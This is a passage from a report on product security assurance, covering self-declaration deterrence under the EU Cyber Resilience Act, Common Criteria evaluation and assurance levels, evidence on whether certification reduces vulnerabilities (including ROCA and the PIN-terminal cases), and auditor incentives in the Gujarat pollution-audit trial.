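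In practice, tests miss some faults, and authorities do not always penalise the vendors they catch. Suppose the authority still tests 5% of products, but its tests reveal only 60% of the faults, and it penalises the vendor in 80% of the cases it finds. Then p is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 2.4%. The expected loss is €120,000, which is less than the €200,000 saving. To make compliance worthwhile again, the authority would have to test at least 84 of the 1,000 products.

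L varies even more between vendors. A well-known brand may lose far more than €5 million in sales after a recall. An importer with assets of €1 million cannot lose more than that, however large the fine, so its break-even p for the same saving is 20%. This may be why the lamp market did so badly, since a trader with little money and no reputation has the least to lose. The Cyber Resilience Act's maximum fines deter only vendors that can pay them. A fine of €15 million would lower the break-even p to 1.3%, but few authorities are likely to impose the maximum on a first offender.

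For a seller outside the EU that ships directly to customers, both p and L can be close to zero. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action shows most third country e-commerce goods* (2026) reports that 4.6 billion small packages entered the EU in 2024. Officials checked about 20,000 items in the operation and found that most goods shipped directly to consumers broke EU rules. One inspected parcel can expose a product that thousands of people have bought, so the chance of discovery is higher than the ratio of checked items to packages. But a seller that loses one listing may be able to open another under a new name.

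### What self-declaration needs

Self-declaration works only if someone can show that a declaration is false. This is straightforward when the requirement is a minimum distance between a live wire and the casing. The Cyber Resilience Act contains some requirements of this sort, such as the rule that a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market. But it also requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", and a vendor can defend a wide range of products as appropriate. Harmonised standards are meant to narrow that range. The problem is harder with AI developers' reports on the risks of their own models, because it is often unclear what result would count as a failure.

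Self-declaration also depends on defects being noticeable. A kettle with bad insulation will fail a bench test, and may give someone a shock that leads to a complaint. A lamp with a weak encryption key works normally until an attacker finds the flaw, and perhaps afterwards too. So that more people might notice such defects, the Act requires makers to have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders, and its preamble encourages them to pay researchers who find flaws. The 24-hour reporting rule should also help authorities, although it relies on makers to report evidence against themselves.

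Because the main check comes after the sale, self-declaration is safest when the harm is reversible. A maker can take back a lamp that interferes with radios and refund the price, but it cannot undo the theft of a family's private recordings once they have been copied. Compensation covers part of such a loss, but only if the victims can trace it to the product and the maker can pay. In OSHA's proceeding, the Commission had cited product liability law as a safeguard. One commenter replied that liability would not deter foreign makers effectively and that an injured person needs knowledge, evidence, time and money to use it. When the harm far exceeds the vendor's assets, even certain detection may not deter the vendor, because its loss stops at bankruptcy and the public bears the rest.

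Finally, self-declaration requires a regulator to inspect products. The Federal Register notice describes large differences within Europe at the time, with some countries choosing products for inspection mainly at random and others mainly following up complaints and accidents. The second method costs less, but a vendor whose defects produce no complaints can expect to escape inspection. Commission staff described enforcement as unsatisfactory and noted that authorities often struggled to identify who had made or supplied a product. Digital products are even harder to inspect because finding their flaws requires scarce security skills.

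Even with all of this in place, the calculation assumes that the vendor knows it is skimping, and many do not seem to. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American certifier, told OSHA that between 14% and 45% of products in eight industries failed when it first tested them. UL sells this testing and did not explain its method, and some makers may have submitted unfinished designs because they expected UL to catch the mistakes. Still, these firms chose to submit their products for testing, which a firm with something to hide would not normally do. The threat of a penalty gives a vendor unaware of its product's faults a reason to test more carefully before it signs the declaration. More testing will usually find the fault in a lamp, but it works much less well for a product whose behaviour its maker cannot predict.

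## How a Common Criteria evaluation works

In a Common Criteria evaluation, a private laboratory checks a product against its vendor's Security Target, and a national body, called the scheme, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Vendors seek certification largely because some customers require it. In the United States, for example, agencies can buy only certified products for national security systems.

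Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the process as an evaluator who tested network products at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. The account covers one laboratory under one national scheme and does not estimate how often each problem occurs, but it shows what happens to a product such as a router during certification.

### Writing down the claims

The router's vendor first decides which parts of the product to submit. These parts are called the "target of evaluation", and the evaluation boundary separates them from the rest of the product. The vendor might include the firmware and the management interface but leave out a cloud dashboard that most of its customers use, in which case the laboratory will not examine the dashboard.

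The vendor can also place a security function outside the boundary. If it states that the customer's directory server will check administrators' passwords, password checking becomes an assumption about the router's surroundings and the laboratory does not test it. Patel accepts that each choice may be reasonable, but warns that enough of them leave little to evaluate. If the vendor draws the boundary too widely, however, it has to supply design evidence for components that it bought from someone else and cannot describe.

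The vendor sets out the boundary and two kinds of requirement in the Security Target. Functional requirements state what the router must do, such as refusing a connection when the other side presents an invalid certificate. Assurance requirements state what evidence the vendor must supply and what the laboratory must do with it. For example, the vendor may have to describe every security interface, and the laboratory may have to repeat some of the vendor's tests. The standard contains catalogues of both kinds, so vendors mostly select requirements instead of writing their own.

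A Protection Profile already sets most of the security requirements for a router. An international technical community maintains one for network devices, and Common Criteria's *News and Events* records that version 3.0 replaced the previous version in December 2023. The vendor still has some choices, such as which permitted encryption algorithms to claim. If the router lacks a mandatory feature, such as local storage for its security logs, the evaluation usually has to wait for new firmware. Patel estimates that one engineer could find such gaps in a week by comparing the product with the profile before the vendor signs a contract.

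### In the laboratory

The evaluator unpacks the router and follows the vendor's instructions to put it in the "evaluated configuration", the exact settings to which the claims apply. The instructions may omit steps or use a menu name from an earlier firmware version, and sometimes the evaluator has to reset the device and start again. A customer's administrator is likely to find the setup harder, since the instructions are usually in a separate supplement that many administrators never read.

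The evaluator then runs the tests that accompany the profile. Suppose the Security Target lists twelve cipher suites, which are combinations of algorithms for encrypting a connection. The evaluator offers them to the router one at a time. If the router accepts only nine, the vendor must correct either the router or the Security Target.

In most of the tests, the evaluator tries to make something forbidden happen. The evaluator might break a chain of digital certificates and check that the router rejects it. The router must reject it for the right reason, so a refusal caused by an unrelated error is not a pass. The reason can be hard to document. For example, when a router rejects a wrong password over an encrypted link, a recording of the traffic shows that the connection closed but not why.

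The tests are less thorough where the router is hard to test. When other devices connect to the router, the evaluator's computer can act as the other device and control every detail. When the router itself has to start the connection, the evaluator depends on whatever commands the vendor provided, and Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device. The evaluator may be able to produce some failures, such as a fault in the hardware that generates random numbers, only on a modified version that the vendor builds for the laboratory. The prescribed tests also check requirements one at a time, so they may miss a flaw that appears only when two features interact.

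The last major task is vulnerability analysis. In a profile-based evaluation like this one, the evaluator searches public sources for known flaws that might affect the router and then tries to exploit them. The evaluator acts as an attacker with "Basic" attack potential, who has limited time, standard equipment and public information. The search covers only components the evaluator knows about, so it may miss known flaws in an old encryption library that the vendor did not disclose. Nobody can write a step-by-step procedure for finding an unknown flaw, so the depth of this work depends on the skill and remaining time of an evaluator whose laboratory the vendor chose and pays.

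### The report and the certificate

The evaluator records each verdict and the evidence for it in an Evaluation Technical Report. Reviewers at the national scheme read this report and can require the laboratory to gather more evidence. The public sees only the Security Target, a shorter certification report and the certificate. A buyer can therefore find out what the vendor claimed and that the product passed, but not how thoroughly the laboratory tested each claim.

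The certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined this version of the router, in this configuration, against the requirements in this Security Target, using the common methodology, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. It does not cover the cloud dashboard, other settings or the next firmware update. It also does not guarantee that the router has no vulnerabilities, and researchers have found serious ones in certified products.

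Certificates stay on the international list of certified products for five years and then move to an archive. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the public records for *sec-certs* and found 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. They write that a certificate takes months or even years to obtain and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Patel gives similar figures, based on their study. These time and cost figures are rough, and neither source breaks them down by level or product type.

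Much of the expense comes from discovering problems late. If a test shows that a claim is false, the vendor may have to pay for new firmware and another round of testing, and changing the Security Target reopens the scheme's review. The tests for a profile are public, so a vendor can avoid some of this expense by running them on its own product before the evaluation.

### The seven levels

Many evaluations outside the United States use the Evaluation Assurance Levels instead of one fixed set of checks. Each level is a package of assurance requirements that includes everything in the level below, sometimes in a stricter form. The table summarises what each level adds, as defined in Common Criteria (2022), and how strong an attacker the product must resist.

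| Level | Evidence added | Testing and analysis added | Attacker resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Short Security Target, basic interface description, user guidance | Laboratory's own tests, search for publicly known flaws | Basic |
| EAL2 | Full Security Target, basic design, vendor's test results | Repeat of some vendor tests, vulnerability analysis using the design | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller design, security controls where the product is developed | Vendor tests that cover the interfaces more completely | Basic |
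| EAL4 | Complete interface description, design of individual modules, source code or its hardware equivalent | Search for flaws focused on suspicious parts of the evidence | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design in a structured notation, well-structured code | Tests of individual modules, planned and systematic search for flaws | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Mathematical model of selected security policies, complete mapping between code and design | Stricter test coverage, more searching vulnerability analysis | High |
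| EAL7 | Formal specification and high-level design | Repeat of all vendor tests, tests down to the implementation | High |

Each level balances assurance against cost. A laboratory should be able to complete an EAL1 evaluation without the vendor's help. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line. A vendor aiming for EAL5 will probably have designed the product for that level. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that experts can analyse mathematically. An ordinary router would be a poor candidate because it has many protocols and settings.

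A higher level does not always require a product to resist a stronger attacker. EAL3 requires more documents and tests than EAL2, but the attacker is the same. The same is true of EAL7 and EAL6. Vendors can also strengthen one part of a package without moving up a level, which the standard calls augmentation. A smart card maker might combine the EAL4 package with the vulnerability analysis of EAL6. People often write the result as "EAL4+", although the plus sign does not show what the vendor added. A vendor cannot leave out part of a package and still claim the level.

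The laboratory tests by sampling, even when it has the vendor's test results. The companion methodology (Common Criteria, 2022) advises evaluators at most levels to test the majority of the product's interfaces at least once but does not expect exhaustive testing. Evaluators also repeat a sample of the vendor's tests, and they may enlarge that sample if the results differ and the vendor cannot explain why.

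Vulnerability analysis has five grades of its own, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest two, the evaluator needs to know the flaws that appear in security bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3, which is part of EAL4, the search should also include conference papers and university theses. At AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator follows up anything suspicious, such as an unnecessarily complicated interface. At AVA_VAN.4 and above, the evaluator must instead plan in advance how to examine all the design evidence.

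### Scoring an attack

An evaluator who finds a weakness must decide whether an attacker of the assumed strength could exploit it. If the answer is not obvious, the evaluator scores how demanding the attack is in five respects and adds up the scores. A higher total means a more difficult attack.

Suppose the evaluator finds that a thief could open the router's case and copy its encryption keys from a memory chip. The points below come from the table in the methodology's 2017 edition.

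| Factor | Range of points | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (more than six months) | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to very few people) | A design document shared under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Several days with the router | 4 |
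| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom-built tool) | Specialised chip-reading equipment | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **21** |

A Basic attacker can carry out an attack that scores up to 9 points. An attack scoring 10 to 13 takes an Enhanced-Basic attacker, 14 to 19 a Moderate one, and 20 to 24 a High one. An attack scoring 25 or more is beyond even a High attacker. The attack on the router scores 21, so it requires a High attacker. The router would fail at EAL6 because of this weakness, but it can still pass at EAL5, where it has to resist only Moderate attackers and the evaluator records the weakness as a "residual vulnerability".

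If somebody posted the confidential design document online, the attack's score would drop by three points to 18, which is within reach of a Moderate attacker. The router would then fail at EAL5 even though it had not changed. Two evaluators' scores could differ by the same three points if they disagreed about whether the attack needs an expert (6 points) or a proficient person (3 points).

The methodology describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for particular technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has its own version of the calculation, which treats access to sample devices separately from the attacker's window of opportunity. The scores are best read as a way to make evaluators' judgements more consistent, not as a measurement of risk.

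If the Security Target assumes that customers will keep the router in a locked room, the evaluator may classify the attack as infeasible, whatever its score. A small shop that keeps its router under the counter would not get the protection this verdict implies.

### Graded depth or one profile for all

The United States no longer uses the assurance levels. Its scheme requires "exact conformance", under which a Security Target must contain everything the Protection Profile requires and may add only the options it allows. Under the older rule of strict conformance, a vendor had to meet the whole profile but could add claims. Ferreira and colleagues found that profiles in Europe specify assurance levels, which customers can choose according to their needs.

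The difference would matter to a router vendor that had built unusually strong protection for its encryption keys. In a graded evaluation, the vendor could claim this protection and pay a laboratory to attack it in depth. Under exact conformance, it could do neither if the profile did not provide for the feature. It would have to commission separate testing, which would not appear on the certificate.

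Two routers that conform exactly to the same version of a profile have met the same core requirements and gone through the same prescribed tests, which helps buyers compare them. At EAL4, even the tests can differ between routers, because each vendor writes its own test plan and the laboratory checks how well the plan covers that vendor's own description of the product.

The countries that recognise one another's certificates have favoured shared profiles for ordinary commercial products. In its *Vision Statement*, the Common Criteria Management Committee argued that more standardisation would help raise the general level of security without badly affecting prices or delaying products. The argument makes sense for routers, which many organisations buy for similar purposes. It is less convincing for smart cards, because a criminal can take one home and attack it for months, and a survey of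 publicly known flaws is weak evidence of how well the card would resist.

The 2022 revision of the standard accommodates both designs. Exact conformance had been on trial as an addendum since 2017, and the revision made it part of the standard. A new Part 4 provides a framework for writing prescribed tests like those the router went through, and a new Part 5 collects the ready-made packages, including the seven levels. The revision also introduced multi-assurance evaluation, which lets a laboratory examine different parts of one product to different depths.

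The change is still under way. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a laboratory's summary of the official policy, schemes stopped accepting most new evaluations under the previous version after 30 June 2024. They accept those with exact conformance until 31 December 2026, and vendors can combine the new standard with old profiles for a year after that. ISO and IEC have meanwhile issued another edition. Its part on assurance requirements, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2026), lists only updated terminology and one missing requirement as the main changes.

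### Europe's scheme and the limits of recognition

The European Union adopted its own scheme based on Common Criteria, the EUCC, in 2024. According to *Implementing EUCC* (2026), a blog post by the laboratory CCLab, the scheme builds on an earlier arrangement used in 17 member states. EUCC certificates have two levels, depending on the grade of vulnerability analysis. "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. Without augmentation, EAL1 to EAL3 therefore correspond to "substantial" and EAL4 to EAL7 to "high".

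These names can mislead, because a product can get a "high" certificate after resisting an Enhanced-Basic attacker, the second weakest of the four kinds. Only AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to an attacker with High attack potential. "Substantial" requires resistance only to a Basic attacker, yet under the Cyber Resilience Act a "substantial" certificate could be enough for a firewall. Buyers who need more resistance have to look up the product's AVA_VAN grade.

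An EUCC certificate is valid throughout the EU at either level, but recognition elsewhere is more limited. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which had 36 member countries by August 2025, is meant to let a vendor certify a product once and sell it in all of them. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's cybersecurity agency, explains that recognition covers certificates based on a collaborative Protection Profile, meaning one developed jointly under the arrangement. For other products, it covers only the requirements up to EAL2, plus those on how the vendor handles reported flaws.

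The ceiling used to be EAL4, as the consultancy Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions* notes, but member countries lowered it to EAL2 in 2014. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* records that in 2012 every country supported the shared profiles but two objected to the EAL2 limit. If a German laboratory evaluates a router at EAL4 without a collaborative profile, Canada has to recognise only the EAL2 part of the work. The vendor may have paid for source code analysis that some of its markets don't have to recognise.

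Some governments also no longer want to run a scheme. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019, although it still recognises other countries' certificates. Its National Cyber Security Centre cited limited demand and argued that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security than designing systems well, being aware of threats and responding to them quickly.

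## Whether higher assurance levels mean fewer flaws

A vendor that moves from EAL2 to EAL4 pays for more documents, more testing and an examination of its source code. Its customers presumably hope for fewer flaws. The best evidence comes from Janovsky and colleagues, who compared 5,356 active and archived certificates with public records of vulnerabilities. Products certified at higher levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as other products, but those vulnerabilities were somewhat less severe on average.

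### Matching certificates to known flaws

The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists publicly disclosed flaws and the products they affect. Its product names differ from those on Common Criteria certificates, so the researchers wrote a program to match the two. The program accepted a match only if the vendor was the same, the main version numbers agreed and the product's name was similar enough to the title on the certificate.

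The program matched 684 certificates, or 13%, to at least one product in the database. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct. That figure doesn't account for matches the program missed. The researchers treat their totals as a lower bound because the program misses some products and some flaws never get into the database.

In all, 362 certified products had at least one recorded vulnerability, about 7% of the certificates. The other 93% may have had flaws that the database doesn't record. For example, the researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smartcards, affecting 23 certificates, because the smartcard industry mostly doesn't report its flaws through this database. They sensibly left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis for this reason. But smartcards and their chips often go through especially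 deep evaluations, so the results below don't show whether deep evaluation works for the products that rely on it most.

### What the correlations mean

The researchers used a rank correlation (ρ), which compares the order of the products by assurance level with their order by number of vulnerabilities. A value of 1 means the orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows some results for the overall level and for individual assurance requirements. Severity is a product's average score on a standard scale from 0 to 10.

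| What is graded | ρ with number of vulnerabilities | ρ with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Vendor's procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The correlation between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities is practically zero. If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this negative about one time in six. Products with higher levels tend to have less severe vulnerabilities. This correlation is probably real, since chance would produce it only about one time in 24,000, but it is modest. Of two affected products with different levels, the one with the higher level will have the less severe vulnerabilities roughly six times in ten, compared with five in ten if the level made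 no difference.

The severity result also rests on fewer products, because average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one recorded vulnerability. The published statistics imply a sample of about 180 products, compared with nearly 3,000 for the result on the number of vulnerabilities.

The last row of the table shows that, unexpectedly, vendors with better procedures for fixing flaws had slightly more recorded vulnerabilities, and more severe ones. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so they did not treat this as a finding. A likely explanation is that vendors with good procedures find and publish more of their flaws. If so, the number of published flaws partly measures how openly a vendor reports them.

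None of this shows that certification caused the difference in severity. Vendors that can afford an EAL4 evaluation may also spend more on secure design, in which case their products would have had fewer severe flaws anyway. Simple products may reach high levels more easily, and they give programmers fewer chances to make serious mistakes. If widely used products tend to have higher levels, the bias could instead hide a real benefit, because more researchers look for flaws in widely used products. Separating these effects would require comparing similar products evaluated at different levels, or versions of the same product before and after evaluation.

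The matching also counts flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory never examined. The assessors of one network camera assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so they probably did not test its network interface. A flaw in that interface would still count against the certificate. Janovsky and colleagues accept that this is technically an error, but argue that it matches what buyers generally expect a certificate to cover.

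### Flaws that were already public

Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product's certification. Some such disclosures are to be expected even after a careful evaluation, because researchers keep looking for flaws during the five years a certificate stays on the list, and a laboratory searching public sources cannot find unpublished flaws.

The other 41% are harder to interpret because they were public before the certificate was issued. The vendor may have patched them in the version that the laboratory examined, but the certification documents usually don't list the patches. The researchers read 25 updates to certified products by hand and found that in at least one case, the vendor fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before it. In several other updates, a flaw was dismissed as outside the evaluated part of the product,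 and the reasons were given in an unpublished report.

The flaws in certified products were ordinary mistakes, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The eight most common types of weakness in a study of open-source projects were all among the 15 most common in these products.

### What four evaluations had covered

Averages cannot show whether a laboratory missed something it should have found or whether buyers misunderstood what it had examined. Individual cases sometimes can.

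In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate, as the trade magazine article *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reports. The evaluation assumed a well-managed network whose users were not hostile. A university case study, METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*, summarises the implied advice as "Don't hook this to the internet, don't run email". The certificate could be accurate but of little use to an office that used the internet and email. In *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), a security researcher criticised the Protection Profile for calling its environment "moderate" risk. He blamed a kind of grade inflation, which he thought came from a fear that people would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

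The case study goes too far when it also claims that an EAL4 rating shows nothing about software quality and that assessors inspect essentially none of the code. The standard now requires vendors to supply source code for EAL4. But the main complaint does not depend on these claims, because a deeper examination of Windows under the same assumptions would still not have covered an attack from the internet.

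The second case concerns the terminals on which shoppers type their PINs. In *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) examined two popular models, bought online for less than $20 each. One, the Ingenico i3300, had passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria Protection Profile that required it to detect or block any added device for capturing PINs. They captured card details and PINs from it with little more than a bent paperclip and some cheap electronics. Both models had also passed Visa's evaluation. One way to pass was to show that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, but the researchers found that neither model met this condition or any of the alternatives.

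Here the requirement covered the attack, but the product did not meet the requirement. The terminal was only "evaluated", although Patel describes it as certified. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains that a licensed laboratory did the work and no national certification body reviewed it. The British banks' trade association, APACS, approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report. APACS refused to name the laboratory, disputed how easy the attack was and kept the terminals in use. GCHQ, the British agency then responsible for Common Criteria, said it would object only if someone falsely called a product "certified". The case is therefore good evidence of what can happen when no national scheme reviews an evaluation, but weak evidence against evaluations that include such a review.

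Too much trust in an evaluation can also harm bank customers. Murdoch and colleagues report that banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence against customers who disputed a payment, often without disclosing the evaluation reports. Without them, a customer's expert could not check what the laboratory had tested.

The third case, a flaw known as ROCA, is the most serious for Common Criteria. Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied a software library that generated encryption keys with a hidden regularity. An attacker who knew only the public half of a key could work out the private half without physical access to the device. According to *Public disclosure* by CRoCS, the university laboratory that helped find the flaw, devices certified at EAL5+ had contained it since at least 2012. As Patel points out, the evaluations had claimed resistance to attackers with High attack potential.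 Buyers had not misread the certificates this time. The researchers noticed the pattern by analysing many smartcard keys, without having to take apart a chip or the library.

The ROCA flaw affected about 800,000 Estonian identity cards, held by more than half of the population, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), a statement by the country's information system authority (RIA). Estonia suspended 760,000 of the cards' digital certificates, which people use to sign documents and prove their identity online. It then fixed the cards with a software update, so it did not have to replace them all.

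The warning had reached Estonia late. Infineon learned of the flaw in February 2017, and an Austrian provider sent a notice to EU member states in June. Janovsky and colleagues explain that the notice named products built on a different certified chip from Estonia's, although both chips used the same faulty library. The Estonian government did not realise its cards had the flaw until about the start of September, shortly before elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

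In 2024, the researcher Thomas Roche disclosed EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software. Small differences in how long a calculation took could reveal a secret signing key. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that an attack requires physical access to the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. EUCLEAK is therefore less dangerous than ROCA for most people, but this does not excuse the evaluators for missing it. Secure chips are supposed to protect their keys even when a thief has the device, and evaluations at the higher levels assume capable attackers. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, issued three new certificates for security chips with corrected software and continued to examine other products. It found that the German identity card was not vulnerable. For other products, BSI relied on manufacturers to tell their customers about updates where necessary.

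### Nine kinds of failure

Patel sorts the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes. Vendors can prevent the first seven in the table by making different decisions, but the last two come from the way Common Criteria works.

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor draws the evaluation boundary badly or leaves important security functions outside it |
| Fit with the Protection Profile | The product lacks something the profile requires |
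| False claims | The product behaves differently from its Security Target, for example by accepting an outdated protocol |
| Evidence | Documents don't match the version in the laboratory, or records don't support the verdict |
| Cryptography | The vendor makes precise claims about components it bought and doesn't fully understand |
| Test coverage | Evaluators test functions less thoroughly when the product makes them hard to reach |
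| Guidance | Instructions don't produce the evaluated configuration, or a secure setting disappears after a restart |
| Vulnerability analysis | Evaluators search for flaws within fixed limits that real attackers don't observe |
| Drift after certification | The product and its settings change, but the certificate still describes one version in one configuration |

The 78% is a share of the kinds of failure, so it doesn't mean that vendors could prevent 78% of all failures. Several of the seven kinds also cause most of their harm before certification. For example, a vendor whose router lacks a required feature loses months and money, but customers don't receive a falsely certified router.

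A product can be certified even when the scope of its evaluation is flawed, as arguably happened with Windows. Murdoch and colleagues give a clearer example from banking. An IBM device for protecting encryption keys had achieved the highest grade under FIPS 140, a separate standard for cryptographic equipment. The evaluation covered the hardware and its core software but not the IBM program that enforced the banks' rules on who could extract keys. Researchers found a way to extract keys by exploiting that program, and the device's elaborate defences against physical tampering did not prevent the attack.

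Cryptography is a particular problem because vendors often buy the most sensitive parts from other companies. Patel describes vendors that could not document the source of random numbers inside a licensed chip, and devices with too little storage for the data needed to assess that source. Card makers likewise inherited the ROCA flaw with Infineon's library. Even a sound component can cause problems if the buyer uses it wrongly. Janovsky and colleagues discuss a certified smartcard that contained a certified cryptographic library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. According to the library's Security Target, the fast set lacked certain protections, but the card's developers had probably used it by mistake.

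Patel classifies both ROCA and the PIN terminal under vulnerability analysis, and EUCLEAK seems to belong there too. A limited search can't find every vulnerability, whatever the vendor does. The last class, drift, helps explain why so many vulnerabilities appear after certification.

### The case for certification

Common Criteria evaluations find real problems, such as false claims about encryption. Patel notes that published Security Targets record corrections made during evaluation, including one case where a vendor widened its evaluation boundary after comments from the certifier. These corrections benefit customers but don't appear in any count of flaws found later.

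Patel also argues that searching public sources reliably catches known flaws in bought-in components, provided the vendor discloses those components. "Reliably" may be too strong, given the product whose three published flaws remained unfixed for three years after certification. Checking for known flaws is still worthwhile when many attackers use them.

Certification also helps by creating a public record, which often names other certified components inside a product. Janovsky and colleagues used these records to automatically link 16 certificates to the ROCA flaw and find 119 more that referred to those 16. For a separate flaw in a security chip, they identified six certificates that matched the vulnerable versions, while the original researchers had reported one. These links don't prove that a product is vulnerable, but its owner can use them to decide what to check.

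Researchers can count the published flaws in an uncertified product, but unlike with a certified one, they usually have no precise record of what the vendor claimed and what an outsider checked. This makes it hard to prove whether certification makes buyers safer. The case for certification seems strongest for products such as routers, where false claims and known flaws are a large part of the problem. It seems weaker for secure chips, because their buyers also need the laboratory to find unpublished flaws.

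## How the choice and payment of assessors affects results

A vendor seeking a Common Criteria certificate can compare laboratories on price, speed and how many questions they ask. Murdoch and colleagues see a clear conflict of interest, because the vendor selects and pays the laboratory and benefits from an easy evaluation. A strict laboratory may lose the vendor's next product to a competitor.

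According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, the designers of Common Criteria knew about this danger and relied on national authorities to license the laboratories and discipline bad ones. But by 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards were complaining about lost business. Neither paper measures how often leniency occurs, so this evidence is testimony from informed critics.

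Authorities may have reasons to protect a laboratory. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments thought that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government gave way because it could win the argument only by challenging a laboratory it had licensed, which would have damaged confidence in the whole scheme.

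An assessor faces much the same calculation as a vendor that considers skimping. Suppose a laboratory expects €100,000 in future profit from a client that will leave if its product fails. If an undeserved pass has a 1% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed €10 million to outweigh that profit, but at a 20% chance it only has to exceed €500,000.

### A trial with 473 factories

The best evidence on whether better incentives work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's air emissions and waste water. Factories paid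 about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 factories under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory.
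- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' results earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Source of the readings | Old system | New system |
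|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particle limit, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' checks. The new system cut this gap to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

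Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is a 28% reduction according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' research network. The size of this reduction is less certain than the size of the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

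The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

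The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Under the old system, auditors already had to change clients after three years and risked disqualification for filing false reports, but these rules were clearly not enough on their own.

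Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. Software now assigns auditors at random. Factories still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor. This suggests that a regulator can remove much of the conflict of interest without finding another source of funds, although the trial did not test this arrangement.

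### From pollution to software

A pollution reading is easy to repeat. The engineers repeated the auditors' readings using the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks, so a large difference was good evidence that someone had cheated or been careless. Some security tests are also easy to repeat. If a laboratory reports that a router rejects an outdated protocol, a second laboratory can check this in minutes.

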